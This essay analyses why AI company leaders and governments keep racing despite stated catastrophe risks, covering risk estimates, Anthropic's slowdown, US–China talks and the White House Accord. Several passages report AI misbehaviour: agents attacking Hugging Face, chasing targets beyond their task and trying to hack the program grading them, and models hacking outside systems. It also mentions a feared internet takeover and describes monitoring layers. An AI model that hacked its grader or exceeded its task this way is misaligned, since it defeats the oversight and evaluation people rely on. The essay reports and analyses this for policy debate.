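The heads of most leading AI companies have clearly considered the danger. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Musk's range as 10% to 30%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". These statements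 refer to somewhat different disasters, and none of them comes with a calculation.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the main exception. He calls the risks overblown, which would put him among those who judge them negligible. But Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are racing, so he would have reason to say this even if he were worried.

The usual reason for accepting a 10% risk is that AI will do enormous good. Amodei expects it to cure most major diseases, and has described surviving an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, which is an optimistic guess, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of humanity. By that measure, delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra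 year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so on his own estimates the medical benefits justify building AI but not rushing to build it. Only the fear that somebody else will build it first can justify rushing.

After years of warning about AI, Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had realised it was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He discounts the danger in deciding to take part, because he thinks his own company hardly changes it. He thought the result would most likely be good, but added that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He has accepted the risk, though few of the other eight billion people exposed to it would find his reason adequate.

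### Why people build what they fear

Musk's remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares think any superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. They accept that incentives explain part of the race. An engineer may think one person's work hardly affects the outcome, and the job pays extremely well. But they think relying on this explanation makes the builders sound more calculating than they are.

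Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation is that people in AI have got used to the danger. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Even the low end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times higher, yet AI researchers exchange such numbers in casual conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to anaesthetists, whose patients died at a rate of 1 to 10 per 10,000 for more than two decades. The anaesthetists thought this rate was low because surgery was more dangerous. After they adopted simple monitoring standards, the death rate fell about a hundredfold.

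The comparison with bridges leaves out competition. If an engineer refuses to build a dangerous bridge, the danger goes away, but if an AI company stops, its rivals keep racing. The comparison with anaesthetists is better, because a whole profession tolerated a risk that it could have reduced quite cheaply.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives don't quite believe what they say. An executive can repeat an argument about extinction without picturing their own friends and children dead, and Yudkowsky and Soares seem to see the calm tone of such discussions as a sign of this. If they are right, an executive who quotes a 20% risk may still plan as if it were zero. That would be dismissal, so an executive who publishes a risk estimate may still be showing probability neglect. But tone is weak evidence, since people with serious illnesses often discuss their chances calmly too.

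The most convincing argument that leaders overlook the danger is that people who found it overwhelming mostly did not start AI companies. Suppose 100 people estimate the risk, and their errors cancel out on average. If only the ten least worried start companies, the industry's leaders will underestimate the danger, even if none of them is unusually biased.

Some founders got into AI partly out of fear. Musk helped to start OpenAI because he feared what Google might build, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. AI companies may therefore tend to be led by people who thought the danger was real and believed they could handle it better than others. Such confidence is common in founders, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it leads them to underestimate the risk.

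They also doubt that fear of China explains the race, since OpenAI's founders did not give that reason at the start, in 2015. But Chinese AI was much weaker then, and Altman was giving that reason by 2017. A reason adopted late may be an excuse, but it may also have become true in the meantime.

### What changed in September 2026

Probability neglect is hard to detect from a leader's single decision under one set of odds. The evidence changed in the summer of 2026, which made it possible to see which leaders changed their minds.

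Amodei gave two reasons for his call on 12 September to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process that could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

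He wrote that the 2023 proposals to slow down had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he thought extra time would be very useful. Whether or not he was right in 2023, he has changed his advice in response to evidence, which someone who ignored the probability of danger would have no reason to do.

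Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Many of their employees had already gone further. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 people at AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of development. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that September and accused them of gambling with people's lives. In The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he says that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone this decade.

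Coxon gave up a well-paid job to say this, so he probably believes it. His account suggests that at least the people he worked with knew about the danger and discounted or accepted it.

Amodei promised less than he recommended. Anthropic committed on its own only to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The slowdown he recommended requires other companies, and eventually other governments, to take part. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought this condition showed that the companies were not sincere. In a post that Garekar quotes, he wrote that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

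Sacks's argument doesn't show that the companies are insincere. He is right that no law stops a company from pausing, but a sincere company would also ask everyone to stop together if it thought that pausing alone would barely reduce the danger.

### Words and costly actions

Company heads have other motives for warning about AI. Sacks mentioned that rules could protect the leading companies from newer rivals, and that a company whose AI enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous legal claims. A warning also advertises the product, since a system that could take over the internet must be powerful. In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump asks when the leaders of any industry have ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to make the company heads look foolish, but if the rules really would be that expensive,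 asking for them is fairly good evidence of sincerity.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of how seriously its leaders take the danger than the essays they write. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Huang Tianyuan's *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Altman also said it would be unwise to take OpenAI public in 2026 while so many safety problems were coming to a head. At the time, Anthropic was still planning to sell shares before the November elections.

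In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) concludes that Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He notes that all three of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf trusts Altman and Musk much less and does not think they believe what they say.

On the share sale alone, though, Altman looks like the more worried of the two, the reverse of Karpf's ranking. But a company may delay a share sale because its finances are not ready, and one that goes ahead may want the money for safety research as well as for computing power. Quartz reports that Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", so he apparently knows that money can affect judgment, though knowing this may not be enough to protect his own.

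### Anthropic's dropped promise

In the safety policy it adopted in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors kept going. The new policy calls for a delay only if Anthropic considers itself the leader of the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

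This is a clear case of discounting a shared risk. Anthropic said that its own pause would no longer reduce the danger much, not that the danger had become smaller. The company head who believes the risk is 20% but acts on 1% reasons the same way. The condition about leading the race is consistent with this reasoning, because a leader's pause does more to slow everyone down.

The reasoning is also convenient for Anthropic. A company that had never intended to pause would give the same explanation once keeping its promise hurt its business. The promise might have done some good beyond Anthropic's own models, since rivals and governments could have used it as a template for rules that bound everyone.

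Karpf thinks Anthropic will revise Amodei's September proposals too if they get in its way. Amodei compares his outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines.

In his essay, Amodei also defended Anthropic's overall strategy. He argued that if Anthropic did not build advanced AI, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian states would get it first, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore looks for a middle way, succeeding commercially while pushing its competitors to compete on safety. Amodei wrote that companies should pursue self-improving AI "very carefully, if at all".

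This explains why Anthropic builds a technology it fears, but it doesn't show that building it is safe. A company can fear a technology and want to be the one that builds it without contradicting itself. But the middle way works only if competitors copy Anthropic's caution more than its speed, and by September Amodei thought the industry was moving too fast. Whether or not it works, Anthropic's leaders have described the risk at length, so probability neglect is a poor explanation for why they take it.

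### Two presidents' governments

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told Axios that the next few years would decide both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether the United States or China came out ahead. The dangers he listed included the spread of lethal weapons to many more people, mass job losses and a flood of misinformation. He wanted the government to work with AI companies to protect the American lead and to shape the rules for using AI around the world.

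Sullivan had clearly considered the risk, and he did not call it negligible. He treated falling behind China as a comparable danger and wanted to address both at once. The Biden White House therefore seems to have knowingly accepted some risk to stay ahead. However, none of the three dangers he listed was AI escaping human control. A government can weigh weapons and job losses carefully and still give too little thought to the outcome that worries Amodei. Sullivan was also speaking at the end of his time in office, when he had a record to defend and no longer faced an election.

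US House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position in September 2026. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he would not give up the US lead over China, and he told people not to panic.

Trump responded to Amodei by telling reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Superville and Tang of the Associated Press. The next day he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

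By saying "won't happen", Trump put the probability at zero. He can't have been unaware of the danger, since several of the country's best-known executives had just warned about it and he had met Altman the week before. Of the four states of mind, his words fit the careless form of the judgment that the risk is negligible. He gave no reason to think that the Hugging Face attack was harmless or that stronger agents would behave better. Calling a warning a hoax doesn't show that it is wrong, because people with bad motives can still be right. He had also dismissed fears of extinction a few days before Amodei's essay, so the essay doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

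But politicians have good reasons to sound more certain than they are. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, voters in both parties were turning against data centres, and Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping. A president who privately put the risk at 5% might have told reporters that it was zero, to avoid alarming voters or weakening his position in talks with China. The Associated Press also reports that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation and said that winning would help to deal with the risks. That argument assumes the danger is real and justifies accepting it by treating the race as a safety measure.

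Trump's government has acted on at least one AI risk. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that hackers could get around the models' safeguards. Officials have seen many cyberattacks and can easily picture another. If Trump neglects the probability of any AI risk, it is the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody has experienced on a catastrophic scale.

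There is much less evidence about what China's leaders think. Xi has spoken about AI's risks in general terms but has never said publicly how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, so he could be in any of the four states of mind.

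## Whether better information, framing or agreements slow the race

We can't directly observe Xi's or Trump's reasoning, but we can observe what changes their decisions. Each explanation of the AI race predicts that a different remedy will help, so trying better information, different framing or agreements can test which explanation is right.

### What each explanation predicts

| If the race comes from | This should slow it | This should do little |
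|---|---|---|
| Leaders' misjudgment | Clearer information about the risks, and less talk of winners and losers | Offers of a verified agreement, since leaders see no shared loss to prevent |
| Incentives | Limits that bind every competitor and that each can verify | Information and voluntary promises |
| A contest worth winning | Limits on dangers both sides share, if the balance of power stays the same | Appeals to give up a lead |
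| A story that interested parties promote | Exposing who profits, or changing what is profitable | Better estimates of the risk of catastrophe |

The test is imperfect because a leader may slow down for reasons unrelated to the remedy, just as patients with a virus often recover while taking antibiotics. The companies may also need a different remedy from the countries.

### Clearer information about a shared danger

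No experiment seems to have tested whether risk information slows down people who build AI. The nearest evidence comes from games about climate change, in which everyone loses if too few people make a sacrifice. For *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay €120 into a common fund, an average of €20 per student. If a group fell short, its members risked losing whatever they had kept, with a probability they knew in advance.

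| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | What each student kept if all paid their share | What each could expect if nobody paid | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

These students took probability into account. They paid when the danger was high and mostly kept their money when it was low, which was sensible at 10%. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, because people would lose far more than €40. But even at 90%, half the groups failed, although every member knew the odds. Good information got most of these groups close to the target, but some members left the last few euros for others to pay.

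In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players knew about a disaster they could pay to prevent. When groups of ten knew exactly how much they had to pay, they nearly always paid it. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. But when they knew only that the required amount lay within a range, cooperation collapsed. Barrett and Dannenberg explain this with game theory. If players know the required amount, each has a strong reason to pay because one missing contribution can ruin everyone. Uncertainty about the amount removes that reason and turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

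It is very unclear at what point AI becomes dangerous. Experts argue about whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%, but if Barrett and Dannenberg's result carries over to AI, it would help more to know which capabilities make a model dangerous. A government could then forbid anyone to develop those capabilities without certain safeguards. This would slow the race by changing incentives, without correcting anyone's bias, so even if better information slowed the race, that would not prove that bias had caused it.

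### Calling it a race

The name of a game can affect how people play it. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play the same prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. About two thirds cooperated when it was called the "Community Game", and about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Tore Ellingsen and colleagues later found, in *Social Framing Effects* (2012), that the effect disappeared when the players moved in turn and the second could see the first player's move.

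The name therefore seems to change what players expect of each other more than what they want. If governments behave like these players, talk of a race does the most harm when neither side can see what the other is building. A reliable way to check would then have the same effect as better language, even if some politicians kept talking about winning.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about AI in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Each respondent read a nationalist message, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no message. They then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to keep up with China, and working with China to avoid an arms race. The warning reduced support for the military investment, but the messages otherwise made little difference. Ratings of the two policies were almost unrelated, so many people apparently saw no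 conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

That survey is old, and it measured opinions about military spending, not about rules for AI companies. A 2025 Gallup poll, which is closer to the present dispute, found that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But a poll can't show whether talk of a race with China would change those answers, because everyone gets the same question. There also seems to be no framing experiment on presidents, their advisers or the heads of AI companies, whose choices the psychological explanation is about.

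If zero-sum framing had a large effect on the American public, voters would probably be more willing to give up safety rules after years of hearing it. Their actual attitude fits better with the view that talk of a race is aimed at officials, though voters may not have been listening.

### Training people out of a bias

Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015) that training reduced several biases, which psychologists had long doubted was possible. People either watched a video or played a computer game that explained the biases, such as looking only for evidence that confirms one's opinion. The games, which also gave players practice and feedback, reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% at both times.

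Training can also affect people's decisions when they don't know they are being tested. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave graduate students a business case in which a motor racing team had to decide whether to race despite a history of engine failures. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew. Students who had already taken the training were less likely to choose to race.

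None of this research trained people out of zero-sum thinking or probability neglect, but its results give some idea of what such training might achieve. In the invented example, second place in AI is worth 80, but both sides think it is worth nothing. If training removed 24% of that error, they would value second place at about 19. They would still race, because restraint only becomes a stable choice at about 56, which would require removing about 70% of the error. The one-paragraph reminder that corrected most of Meegan's students was roughly that effective, but it stated a rule nobody disputed, and no such rule exists for the value of second place in AI.

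Davies and Roy-Stang distinguish remedies that individuals apply to their own thinking from remedies that an organisation builds into its procedures. An AI company could, for example, require each team to list several possible harms before deciding which to work on, instead of acting on the first that comes to mind. For people as busy as presidents, procedures seem more promising than training because they still work after people forget what they were taught.

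Davies and Roy-Stang also cite experiments in which people judged probabilities better after drawing samples from a distribution themselves. This might correct the false sense of safety that comes from never having experienced a catastrophe. An official who watched 100 simulated futures, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. But somebody has to choose the 5% figure, and an official who thinks the risk is a hoax will dismiss the simulation as well.

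### Rehearsing the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which people act as governments and AI companies, decide what to develop, and deal with the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could lose its advantage to theft.

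This fits the incentive explanation rather well. People who had come to an exercise about the dangers of AI still raced, and their agreements were weakest where they could not enforce them. However, the game's designers decide what players can gain by racing, so the players' behaviour partly reflects the designers' opinions. The facilitators also had no comparison group, and nobody seems to have measured whether playing changed anyone's later decisions at work. A president who plays may learn how quickly a race can get out of control, but may just as easily conclude that it is best to be ahead when that happens.

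### Exposing who profits

If companies promote the race because it pays, telling the public about their interests may not weaken their influence. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate guesses, about $20 when they earned more for high guesses, and about $24 when they also had to disclose that incentive. People did not discount the advice enough, so their guesses were higher with disclosure than without it.

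Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had disclosed their conflicts of interest. AI companies, which are fairly open about wanting government contracts, could react the same way. Changing companies' incentives would probably do more than disclosure, for instance by making them liable for the damage their models cause.

Amodei thinks competition can change companies' incentives even without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that other companies then became much more interested in those practices, and he calls this process a "race to the top". He gives no figures, and the process can only spread practices that attract staff or customers. Letting in outside evaluators may well appeal to safety researchers, but shareholders are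 less likely to favor a year-long pause in development.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In the autumn of 2026, governments and companies tried several of these remedies within about ten weeks. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax shortly before Xi arrived for a state visit in late September. The two governments then agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other.

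The White House called its talks with China a dialogue on "super intelligence", which is Trump's new name for AI of every kind. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House reported that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese announcement refers simply to AI. The name therefore doesn't show that either government takes the idea of a machine far smarter than people more seriously than before.

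The agreement limits nothing, and neither country slowed down because of it. A hotline is meant mainly to stop an accident from turning into a war, which both sides want to avoid even if each is determined to win the race. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years.

Talking can do more than that if the two countries are in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues had students play such a game. Without communication, the players usually chose the safe option and missed the better result. When both could announce their plans first, they got the better result, even though the announcements weren't binding. Governments have more reason to lie than students playing for a few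 dollars, but a dialogue takes little effort to try.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The two governments were more precise about tariffs, where the talks covered reductions of about $60 billion.

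Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was the most specific result of their talks, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement afterward. It seems to extend a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target or only glances at a screen while the AI chooses them.

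A promise like this is also hard to verify, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or a program made a decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launches, and suggests that such systems might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A country that felt it was behind would therefore have the strongest reason to break the promise.

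Neither government gave up any part of the competition. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips to China. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip limits could test the truce between the two countries.

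The two governments cooperated on dangers they share, such as accidental war, and kept competing over chips, which is close to what one would expect if the contest is real. The cooperation is harder to explain if Trump sees everything about AI as zero-sum, because he would then have no reason to want a channel for incidents. He may think in zero-sum terms about leadership in AI but not about accidents, or he may have wanted a friendly announcement for a state visit.

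### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of checks:

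1. controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and afterwards
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them
4. an independent committee of the company's board that oversees everyone else and makes sure problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no legal force, but it leaves open the option of making the checks law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

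Nothing in the four layers limits how powerful a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the same day OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent, while The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility", as if the matter were settled.

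The signers of the accord never promised to slow down, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed attempt to slow the race. It is better evidence about which safety measures competitors will accept without a law. The signers accepted checks on themselves that imposed little burden and that their rivals accepted too. Even Huang signed, though he thinks the risks are overblown. The accord contains none of the government penalties that Karpf thinks outside monitoring needs.

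One part of the text does suggest that information changes minds, at least when it comes from an incident. It requires companies to make sure that their models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways, which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently done or come close to doing. Trump and the executives included a danger they had seen, as people who learn about risk mainly from experience would. People who learn this way may do less about dangers that nobody has experienced.

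### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei went further and proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI, based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to mandatory testing, give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. The government would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had kept up.

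Unlike the accord, this would limit the pace itself. It is also meant to draw the kind of clear line that helped Barrett and Dannenberg's players cooperate. But it is only a proposal from one company head, and Trump wants companies to police themselves.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would start slowing down on its own. It put off the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect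 misuse, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, while the law Amodei proposes would make it and its competitors wait 60 to 90. The gap suggests that Anthropic takes the danger seriously enough to wait, but that competition keeps it from waiting longer. The example illustrates the incentive explanation, though it comes from a single company.

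The delay slows Anthropic only modestly. METR, an independent group that had studied the company's internal data, estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even a year that included a six-week halt to all work would bring about 1.8 years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic is postponing only one stage of training, so the loss should be smaller. Amodei argues that six weeks is still substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

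The simplest incentive models don't predict even this much, because in them a company that slows down alone just falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better, because Anthropic is in front and, in that model, a leader that pauses lowers the danger.

Those who think commercial interests drive the race can point to the timing of Anthropic's share sale. Karpf (2026) complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay it. The company raised $81 billion on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the slowdown, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. If investors thought caution would make Anthropic more valuable, slowing down was not much of a sacrifice. But a share price can jump for many reasons, and Amodei could hardly have known that it would.

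It is too early to say whether other companies will match the six-week delay. If they do, that will be some evidence for Amodei's race to the top, but if they use the time to catch up, Anthropic will have a good reason to make its next delay shorter.

### A treaty that rivals kept

Rivals have given up weapons before. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

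The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to trust each other. Each gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors could visit those locations at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories around the clock. The Soviet factory still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray containers as they left.

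The treaty was easier to verify because it banned a whole class of missile. Finding one missile was enough to prove that a country had cheated, whereas under a limit of 500 an inspector would have had to know about all the others too. Equal limits also meant that neither country had to accept having fewer of these missiles than the other, although the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many to reach zero. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a hidden missile or two would not have decided a war.

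Even so, verification risked exposing a country's secrets to its rival. American negotiators first demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time. When the Soviet side accepted the idea in 1987, the Americans backed away from it because they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own secret facilities.

Why the Soviet Union agreed is less clear. Reagan had proposed banning these missiles in 1981, and Moscow had refused. By 1987 the United States had placed new missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, the Soviet economy was struggling, and Gorbachev had come to power with different ideas about security. The deployment of the new missiles before the deal supports Anthropic's view that rivals make deals under pressure. Gorbachev's role supports the view that leaders' beliefs matter, since an earlier Soviet leadership had responded to the same missiles by walking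 out of the talks.

AI meets few of the conditions that made the treaty work. Nobody wants to ban it entirely, so a treaty would have to set limits, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software. Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to check, because only someone inside the company could tell what its newest model was being used for. China would have to let foreign evaluators into its best laboratories, and the United States would have to let Chinese evaluators into Anthropic and OpenAI, where they might steal the models. Hiding an AI project could also give a country a growing lead, which hiding a missile does not.

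The same article suggests that advanced AI might eventually help by monitoring agreements, or by letting countries make commitments they can't break. A monitoring system that both sides trusted could check a data centre without showing its secrets to either, but they would first have to agree on who would build the system.

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and left it in 2019.
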